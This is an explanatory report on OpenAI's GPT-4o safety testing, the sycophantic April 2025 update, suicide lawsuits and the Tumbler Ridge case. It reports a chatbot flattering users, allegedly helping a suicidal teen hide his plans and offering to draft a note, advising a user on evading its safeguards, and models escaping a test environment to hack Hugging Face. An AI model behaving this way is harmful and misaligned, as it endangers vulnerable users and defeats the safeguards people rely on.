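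OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its framework in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and said the risk was hard to evaluate before release.

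### How a week became months

The *Post* had described a week of evaluations for catastrophic harm, but headlines almost immediately broadened this to safety testing in general. The Washington Examiner's headline of 12 July 2024 was *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. The Decoder's was *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week*, although its article did mention the catastrophic-risk protocol.

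The claim then grew in the courts. Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her daughter Alice's suicide. Her lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and rushed out the model after "compressing months of safety testing into a single week". They cite no source for either claim in the passages that make them. The earlier reporting supports some parts of their account much better than others:

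| Allegation | What the earlier reporting supports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI compressed testing into a week | True of the final catastrophic-risk evaluations, as OpenAI's representative confirmed |
| The testing would otherwise have taken months | Not in the *Post* or *Fortune* accounts |
| An employee admitted that the party came first | The *Post* quoted this line from an anonymous person and did not say whether they worked at OpenAI |
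| Altman personally overruled the safety team | *Fortune*'s source said that Murati refused the extra time |
| Altman promised to do more on safety, then rushed the launch | The warning he was answering came after the launch |

The last allegation has the order of events wrong. Carrier's lawyers quote the warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then Altman's reply that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and then allege that he rushed out GPT-4o "instead". But Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, posted the warning when he resigned, days after the launch, so Altman's reply also came after GPT-4o was released.

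The allegation that Altman overruled his safety team may still prove correct. As chief executive, he could have set the date that Murati said she could not move, and the *Post* attributed that date to the company's leaders. However, *Fortune*'s report that Altman pushed for a release while staff objections were overruled was about o1, which OpenAI launched four months after GPT-4o. The two launches are easy to confuse because the same article covers both.

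The word "months" could come from a comparison with other models. According to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, eight OpenAI employees and outside testers said they had been given "just days" for evaluations that would normally take "several months". They had been given six months to review GPT-4. These accounts support an argument that GPT-4o should have had months of testing, but they don't show that OpenAI had planned months of testing for it and then cut them. There was also no earlier launch to use as a standard for the framework's tests, because GPT-4o was the first major model to go through them.

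### The evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has produced sworn evidence about how the company reviews its models. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages in January 2026, including parts of depositions from Altman, Murati and several former board members. Two of those board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, played key roles in firing Altman in November 2023, half a year before GPT-4o came out, so they are better placed to describe how OpenAI treated its board than how it tested GPT-4o.

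Murati's testimony is more relevant. She said Altman told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, which she believed was untrue. But her testimony does not prove that GPT-4o skipped its own review. The system card records that the Safety Advisory Group considered GPT-4o's results and recommended its rating, and the *Post*'s sources complained that the review was rushed, not that OpenAI skipped it.

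Murati could also be an important witness in the families' lawsuits. If *Fortune*'s source is right, she refused the safety team's pleas for more time, so she should know who set the launch date and whether anyone asked Altman to move it. Lawyers could ask her about both under oath. She would have to defend her own conduct while describing Altman's.

### Would a longer test have found the harm?

Even if OpenAI cut the testing badly short, a family would still have to connect the lost time to a death. The best argument that the lost time mattered comes from GPT-4. Testers had six months with that model and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly, so a one-week test would have missed them.

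During early testing, OpenAI noticed users talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, in phrases such as "This is our last day together." The company called these instances apparently benign but wrote that it needed to study how such effects might develop over longer periods and among more varied users. It also recognised that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. More time before the launch would have let OpenAI begin studying these effects, and the findings might have changed the product.

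More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it for different tests. Its automated safety tests checked whether GPT-4o would give instructions for self-harm, and the model got a perfect score for avoiding unsafe answers in both text and speech. Repeating this check for another three months would presumably have produced much the same result. A chatbot can refuse to describe a method of suicide and still agree with a despairing user that life will not improve, or encourage them to confide in it instead of their family.

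The red teamers had a wider brief than the automated tests, including self-harm and the risk that users would treat the model as human. Some had expertise in psychology, healthcare or child safety, and many held conversations with several turns. But trying to break a model over an afternoon is different from returning to it every night out of loneliness. To find the harm the families describe, OpenAI would have needed to follow real users for weeks, with their consent, or simulate long relationships in which a distressed person's mood worsens. It would also have needed to judge the whole conversation as well as each reply.

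Carrier's own lawyers write that ChatGPT continued to respond appropriately to Alice throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o became the model she used, and they blame later updates for the change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so the model Alice used in 2025 differed from the one testers rushed to evaluate in May 2024. A longer test that May could not have detected a fault that OpenAI introduced the following year.

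This makes the week of testing in May 2024 less important to Carrier's case than her lawyers suggest, at least as a cause of the death. They could still use it as evidence that OpenAI put speed ahead of safety. They would probably do better to ask how the company reviewed the updates.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of those reviews in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: the model flattered users and agreed with them even when this was untruthful or bad for them. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, explains why the company's tests had not stopped the release.

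OpenAI scores a model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users, and trains the model to write more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

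Several checks then stood between the new model and the public:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- OpenAI's own experts spent time talking to the model, and some of them felt that its behaviour was "slightly off".
- Safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though staff also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
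- A small group of ordinary users tried the model, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI launched the update despite the experts' unease because users had responded positively. It later called this "the wrong call".

None of the experts explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But OpenAI conceded that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and that no test in the release process tracked it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, which it had flagged for further study in the system card nine months earlier, but had not made that research part of its release decisions.

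This failure differed from the one employees described in 2024, and OpenAI did not attribute it to a shortage of time. Some testers had noticed a problem before the launch, but the company gave more weight to a measure that rewarded the fault. A longer trial with the same thumbs-up buttons might have made the update look even better. OpenAI came close to this conclusion in its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

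OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began replacing the update with the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The faulty version was live for less than a week, so it cannot by itself explain conversations that went wrong over several months. Carrier's lawyers also blame updates from before and after it.

The post-mortem is still some of the best evidence available about OpenAI's testing, because the company published it itself and the admissions in it hurt the company. OpenAI acknowledged that it knew of a risk and had no test for it before release, which would help a plaintiff who alleges negligence. It also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time, and that it had not seen as much of this even a year earlier. That may fairly describe what most users were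 doing in May 2024, but it is less persuasive as an explanation for April 2025, when OpenAI's own researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

### What changed afterwards

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let more users try some updates before release. More importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have stopped the April update.

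OpenAI's record on the time allowed for testing is less encouraging. In July 2024, the company committed to allowing more time. When it launched o1 that September, some staff thought the model was not safe enough to release, according to Kahn and colleagues, and the team that refines a model's responses was still working on it after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, disagreed and said the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations. In the *Financial Times* report of April 2025, a person testing o3, a later model, complained that the tests had been more thorough when the technology was less important. These complaints are anonymous, but they come from different people and concern three launches in about a year.

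By 2026, OpenAI had shown that it would delay a model over some risks. That July, it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause their development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August the company delayed the release of a model called Astra because it feared hackers could use it.

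The Astra delay concerned cybersecurity, one of the four risks OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for during the rushed week. A model that fosters emotional dependence is harder to delay, because users in a short trial may well prefer it.

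## What do the suits over ChatGPT users' suicides show about OpenAI's safeguards?

ChatGPT's safeguards against suicide could fail over a long series of conversations, and OpenAI has admitted this in general terms. The families suing the company also say it weakened the safeguards on purpose to keep people talking, but they have much less evidence for that. Their strongest evidence is the users' chat logs and OpenAI's published behaviour rules. They have not produced leaked memos comparable to Meta's emails.

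### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a California teenager, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents searched his devices and found months of conversations in which he had discussed suicide with the chatbot. On 26 August, they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco.

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) sets out the Raines' claims. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, gave no proper warning, acted negligently and broke California's law against unfair business practices. They want damages, age checks and parental controls. They also want OpenAI to delete any models and training data built from minors' conversations that it obtained without appropriate safeguards.

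Their lawyers allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. Five days before he died, it offered to write the first draft of a suicide note.

The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI has publicly called the quoted passages selective, which is different from calling them false. But the logs can't show what anyone at the company knew about Adam, or why his conversations went as they did.

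### From recklessness to intent

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* of 22 October 2025, the family's lawyers now alleged that OpenAI had weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to increase engagement. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the lawyers said this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a deliberate choice fits that description better than carelessness does.

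The legal claims don't depend on intent. They are still mainly product liability, negligence and wrongful death, so the new theory has more effect on the damages OpenAI might have to pay than on whether it is liable.

The lawyers had little evidence from inside OpenAI for the theory. They sued ten unnamed employees because they did not know who had made the decisions. They alleged only "on information and belief" that the company's internal reports showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, and they quoted no such report.

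To prove the theory, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI removed a safeguard and did so to keep people using ChatGPT. Anyone can check much of the first claim, because OpenAI's rules are public.

### Three versions of the rules

OpenAI's earliest published rules for ChatGPT date from July 2022. *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, a catalogue entry for the rules, says they were used in fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes how a model behaves. They were public well before the lawsuit, and Fortune (2023) reported on them when ChatGPT was only a few months old. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a longer description of how its models should behave, and revised it in February 2025, two months before Adam's death.

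The table compares the 2022 passage reproduced in the family's complaint with OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) and the February revision, OpenAI (2025).

| Situation | July 2022 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for content that encourages self-harm | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | The same ban in the same words |
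| Question about painless suicide methods | No example quoted | Sample reply refuses and turns to the user's distress | Sample reply refuses, gives a crisis line and offers to listen |
| User says they may kill themselves | No rule quoted | Help them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources when applicable | Similar, with more detail on empathy; always advise immediate help if the danger is imminent |
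| Leaving the conversation | No rule quoted | The model "should not change or quit the conversation" | The model should "never" do so |

### Did OpenAI remove a safeguard?

OpenAI dropped the flat refusal as its model answer, but the family's lawyers exaggerate what the old rule covered. They say it required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide", when it applied to requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that he wants to die is not obviously requesting such content, though "depicts" is broad enough that a cautious grader might have applied it to much of the conversation that followed.

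The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm survived both changes. In the February revision, it appears in a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations." *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a news alert that presents the family's case, wrongly describes that revision as downgrading the ban to an instruction to take care. The amended complaint more accurately acknowledges that the ban remained, and argues that OpenAI knew it didn't work.

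The news alert also reverses the ranking in OpenAI's documents by calling staying in the conversation the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one. In 2024, users and outside developers could override the instruction to stay, which was a "default", but not the ban, which was a "rule". The 2025 version also gave the ban a higher level of authority than the instruction to stay.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI took suicide off its list of "disallowed content" in February 2025. But the May 2024 version had no list with that name. It stated the ban among its rules, so moving the ban to a different section did not by itself weaken it.

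The timing is also a problem for the family. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from older training documents. GPT-4o came out five days later, so OpenAI can't have trained it on the finished text. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company had trained its models since early 2023 to answer people who mention self-harm with supportive language. If so, OpenAI had dropped the flat refusal more than a year before GPT-4o. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, since it published the account on the day the Raines sued, and its training records would be better evidence. The February revision also came too late to explain the discussions of methods that the lawyers date to January.

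The family's argument about the instruction never to leave the conversation is stronger. In both versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI gave examples of bad replies to a suicidal user. One changed the subject, and another said, "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", and then gave a crisis line. Yet in September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended something close to the second reply. According to the amended complaint, they wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal statement by immediately explaining that it was not human and could not provide the support the user needed, and directing the user to other people.

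There is a sensible argument for OpenAI's approach, because a person who confides in a chatbot and gets a stock refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else. But a chatbot that never ends the conversation can also become a substitute for the people who might help. The risk is greater if its safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer, which OpenAI now says can happen. The date OpenAI learned this matters a great deal to the case, because changing "should not" to "never" looks much worse if the company knew by February 2025.

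The quoted chats mostly show ChatGPT breaking OpenAI's rules. The lawyers argue that its replies followed a pattern set by the Model Spec of acknowledging Adam's emotions, reassuring him and keeping him talking. Some of the replies do fit this pattern, but the Model Spec can't fairly be read as permitting an offer to draft a suicide note. Evidence that ChatGPT broke the rules helps the family prove that the product was defective or that OpenAI was careless, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave this way.

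The rules don't reveal OpenAI's motive. In an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said the February revision reinforced its commitment to customisation and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. It has also said its goal isn't to hold people's attention. OpenAI has an interest in making these statements, but the family's claim about engagement is equally untested. Drafts of the rules with staff comments would be much better evidence.

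### What the classifier's scores mean

A moderation classifier automatically scores messages for categories such as self-harm or violence. A score of 90% for self-harm means that the system is fairly confident the message belongs in that category, not that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. A history essay or a song lyric can also score highly.

The developer sets the score above which the system flags a message and decides what a flag triggers. A flag could block the chatbot's reply, show a crisis line, alert a human reviewer or only keep a record, so a high score does not necessarily stop a conversation. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it automatically blocked replies that its classifiers identified as breaking the model's safety training. It also said that some replies got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

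The Raines' lawyers allege the following about Adam's messages:

- The system flagged 377 for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%.
- The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- A photograph of his preparations, which he uploaded hours before his death, scored 0%.

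Fortune (2025) repeated the figure of 377 as something OpenAI's systems had found, but the complaint is less clear about its source. The lawyers sued before they could have obtained OpenAI's records through discovery, and they attribute at least one score to the Moderation API, a version of the classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers. They may have run Adam's chats through it themselves. If so, the figures show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its systems recorded at the time or whether an employee saw it.

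The most quoted figure is the share of Adam's chats containing self-harm language, which allegedly rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. These percentages appear in the news alert, while the amended complaint mentions only a tenfold increase. The alert also puts Adam's use in April at 300 chats a day. If that was typical, about 50 chats a day, or roughly 350 a week, contained self-harm language, which is hard to reconcile with a flag count of "over 20" a week. The lawyers do not explain their method. They may have used a word search for one figure and the classifier for the other, or 300 may have been the count on his busiest day.

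Even by the lower count, Adam's messages triggered the classifier more and more often for months. Hundreds of flags from the same account are much less ambiguous than one. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for signs such as isolation, planning and farewells, and that it never stopped any of his.

They also compare how ChatGPT handles suicide with how it handles copyright, pointing out that it refuses to reproduce song lyrics. But refusing a request is different from ending a conversation. In one of their examples, ChatGPT declines to make an image and then invites Adam to ask for something else. The comparison does show that OpenAI could train a model to refuse some requests reliably, and OpenAI's rules already required ChatGPT to refuse questions about suicide methods.

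### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called the teen's death "a tragedy" but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, which is important context missing from the quoted excerpts. But these referrals do not excuse the replies that allegedly helped him harm himself, because OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT both to offer help and to avoid enabling self-harm. The referrals may even hurt the company, since they suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

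OpenAI also said Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT. He told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years, Insurance Journal reported. He also wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This evidence makes causation harder to prove, but ChatGPT could still have made his situation worse, and the safeguards are meant to protect people who are already suicidal.

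OpenAI's third argument was that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. This is the weakest part of the defence, because OpenAI had written detailed instructions for replying to suicidal users and so must have expected that some users would be suicidal. The New Mexico judge rejected a similar argument from Meta.

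In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. Most legal complaints quote selectively, and this one probably did too. The answer is to let a jury read the rest of the chats.

OpenAI made its most damaging statement on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, it said, a chatbot might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks the rules. This closely resembles what the Raines allege.

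OpenAI's later tests also show that GPT-4o's perfect score at launch was a poor guide to how it would respond to someone like Adam. When OpenAI published results for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, it included GPT-4o's scores on a new test that used several rounds of conversation. According to the amended complaint, GPT-4o avoided giving self-harm instructions 73.5% of the time, compared with 100% on the earlier single-question test. The new test may have been harder in other ways too, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop.

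### How many users show signs of suicidal planning?

Five days after the amended complaint, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which would make the total about 1.2 million people.

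OpenAI produced the estimate by writing detailed definitions of the conversations it was looking for, asking outside mental-health experts to review the definitions, and measuring how often such conversations occurred in real use. It called the result an initial analysis that could change materially.

These conversations are hard to detect accurately partly because they are rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million chatbot users show signs of suicidal planning, which matches OpenAI's rate of 0.15%. A detector that catches 90% of them will find 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in every 200 of the other users, that adds almost 5,000 false positives. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives but did not publish the detector's error rates, so the true figure could be well above or below 0.15%.

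The rarity of suicidal messages also weakens the Raines' claim that OpenAI's classifier detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of them. But rarity is a poor excuse in Adam's case if the classifier flagged his messages hundreds of times.

Altman's figure is much less reliable. The family's news alert reports his estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, and treats it as an admission. The estimate was a guess he made in an interview, not a count from OpenAI's records. He multiplied the number of suicides worldwide by the share of people who use ChatGPT.

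The October report also said that clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The company designed these tests itself, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, an improvement this large suggests that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o safer, though not necessarily with the methods it had in 2024.

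### The other families

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three had survived but said ChatGPT had fed their delusions or caused them other psychological harm.

More suits followed in 2026. In one, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, the same day eight states sued. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the four, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

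By December, 33 suits were proceeding together before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report by Focal News, a small local site. California uses this procedure, called coordination, when separate cases raise the same questions. Each family keeps its own claim, but one judge can settle common disputes and manage discovery for all of them. This could help the families because a document showing what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o may matter in many of the cases.

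Most of the suits claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The plaintiffs generally blame design choices that made ChatGPT seem intimate, agreeable and always available. The same few law firms wrote many of the complaints, and the users' circumstances varied widely, so the number of suits is not independent evidence that the plaintiffs are right.

OpenAI argues, as Character.AI did in Garcia's case, that its chatbot is a service, not a product. The federal judge in that case rejected the argument for claims about the app's design, but her ruling does not bind Schulman. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence.

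KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families on 1 December 2026 as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, which was still a central question in the litigation. No jury verdict had been reported in any of the cases by then, so the claims about what caused each death remain allegations.

### The fights over records

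In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with any videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". Defendants in wrongful-death cases look for witnesses who knew about the person's state of mind, and some of those witnesses probably attended the service. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of Adam's friends, teachers and doctors without asking for the eulogies.

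The two sides also disagreed about how much of the chat transcripts to keep sealed. OpenAI filed them under seal in November, saying it wanted to limit the sensitive material made public. On 17 December, OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. The Raines were willing to make most of the transcripts public, which weakens the suggestion that they were hiding the context.

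Unsealing Adam's transcripts would not reveal what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another. Published accounts of these suits do not indicate that a court has unsealed internal OpenAI messages about suicidal users. Such messages may well exist, given how many of the company's internal papers came out in the copyright litigation and Musk's lawsuit. The Raines' lawyers already cite a June 2025 hearing in the copyright case to argue that OpenAI can train its models to refuse dangerous requests.

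The documents most likely to settle the argument about intent are the drafts of the Model Spec, any early tests of long conversations, and records of what OpenAI did with self-harm flags.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents could link their account to a teenager's and restrict some features, and OpenAI said it would alert them if its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. The family's lawyers called the controls superficial because parents had to find them and switch them on. They also alleged that the controls didn't alert parents when a child discussed suicide. This conflicts with OpenAI's description, but both accounts may be partly true, because a teenager can mention suicide without triggering an alert.

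By late October, ChatGPT was moving some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models, which closed one of the gaps it had admitted after the sycophantic update that April.

OpenAI later added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, telling its models to take extra care with teenagers over self-harm, romantic roleplay, disordered eating and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". The last item is particularly relevant to Adam's case because ChatGPT had allegedly urged him to hide his plans from his family.

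These protections work only if OpenAI knows the user is a teenager. At first it relied on the age people gave when they signed up and on parents who linked accounts. In January 2026, it began using software that predicts from a person's activity whether they are under 18. This should help with children who lie about their age, but it might not have made a difference for Adam because, according to his parents' lawyers, ChatGPT's memory feature had already recorded that he was 16. OpenAI has acknowledged that in the past it set one standard of behaviour for all users.

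The Raines' lawyers complained in October 2025 that GPT-4o was still available, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Two months later, Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in Tech Justice Law's October suit, died by suicide in Lebanon. According to Focal News, his family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. If the dates and the chats are right, GPT-4o cannot fully explain the safeguard failures alleged in these suits. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, so they would have had little reason to look for parental controls.

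## What did OpenAI do when its systems flagged users as dangerous?

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT but did not tell the police. That August, according to a lawsuit, it banned a man who was stalking his former girlfriend and restored his account the next day. OpenAI has confirmed that its staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, so the main dispute in that case is over what the company should have done next. In the suicide suits, nobody has shown that an OpenAI employee saw the users' messages.

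### The banned account

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. They decided that she had broken the policies, and OpenAI closed the account. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this process in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting, and wrote that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

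About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to The Standard's account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it. Edelson, which represents victims of the shooting, was summarising press reports. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral, but O'Leary did not say who made the final decision.

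The exact threshold is also unclear. In a statement quoted by The Standard, OpenAI described it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Edelson quotes the company as requiring "an imminent and credible risk". A credible plan that was not imminent would meet the first version but not the second. The internal policy's text would show which version the reviewers applied.

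Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

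The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted investigators after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

### The families and British Columbia sue

On 29 April 2026, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting, according to their lawyers at Edelson PC (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued on 2 September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Global News' *Tumbler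 Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported a total of 37 claims.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. Its lawyers allege that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The allegation goes further than the press reports, in which only some reviewers wanted to call the police. A formal recommendation would damage OpenAI more than a disagreement among staff, and the company's internal messages should show which it was.

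The province also argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". To prove this, it would have to show what the police would probably have done with the information. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so officers would have needed to take the report seriously and do something that would still have prevented the attack the following February.

The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI had a legal duty to act. American law seldom requires anyone to warn of another person's violence. California's best-known exception covers therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim. In a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find the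 second argument harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had discussed whether Van Rootselaar was dangerous.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the Tumbler Ridge claims so that they can be tried in British Columbia. It argues that the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), which suggests it may later argue that those institutions share the blame. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report the account.

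OpenAI is also fighting a demand for records in British Columbia. In February, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and details of its chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press reported that the company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the records. OpenAI then challenged the order in court. The challenge makes it harder to accept that moving the cases to the province's courts would bring the facts out sooner, although a company can reasonably prefer those courts and still dispute a regulator's powers.

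### Why the judge ordered the chats released

On 3 December 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations made public. OpenAI and Altman had asked to keep all of them sealed. The Canadian Press reported how she answered their arguments:

| OpenAI's reason for secrecy | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The RCMP is still investigating | The RCMP had not asked for the chats to stay sealed |
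| British Columbia's privacy law | The reference was "vague", nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government opposed sealing |
| The US Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure of users' messages | OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT |

Corley also called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already reported many of the conversations. *Mother Jones* had published two articles about them that autumn, one of which drew on several unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and advised her on getting around its safeguards.

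The plaintiffs themselves wanted some passages hidden. Corley agreed to withhold advice about weapons, explosives and tactics, and gave the two sides 14 days to propose how to seal it. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies. She set the release for 8 December.

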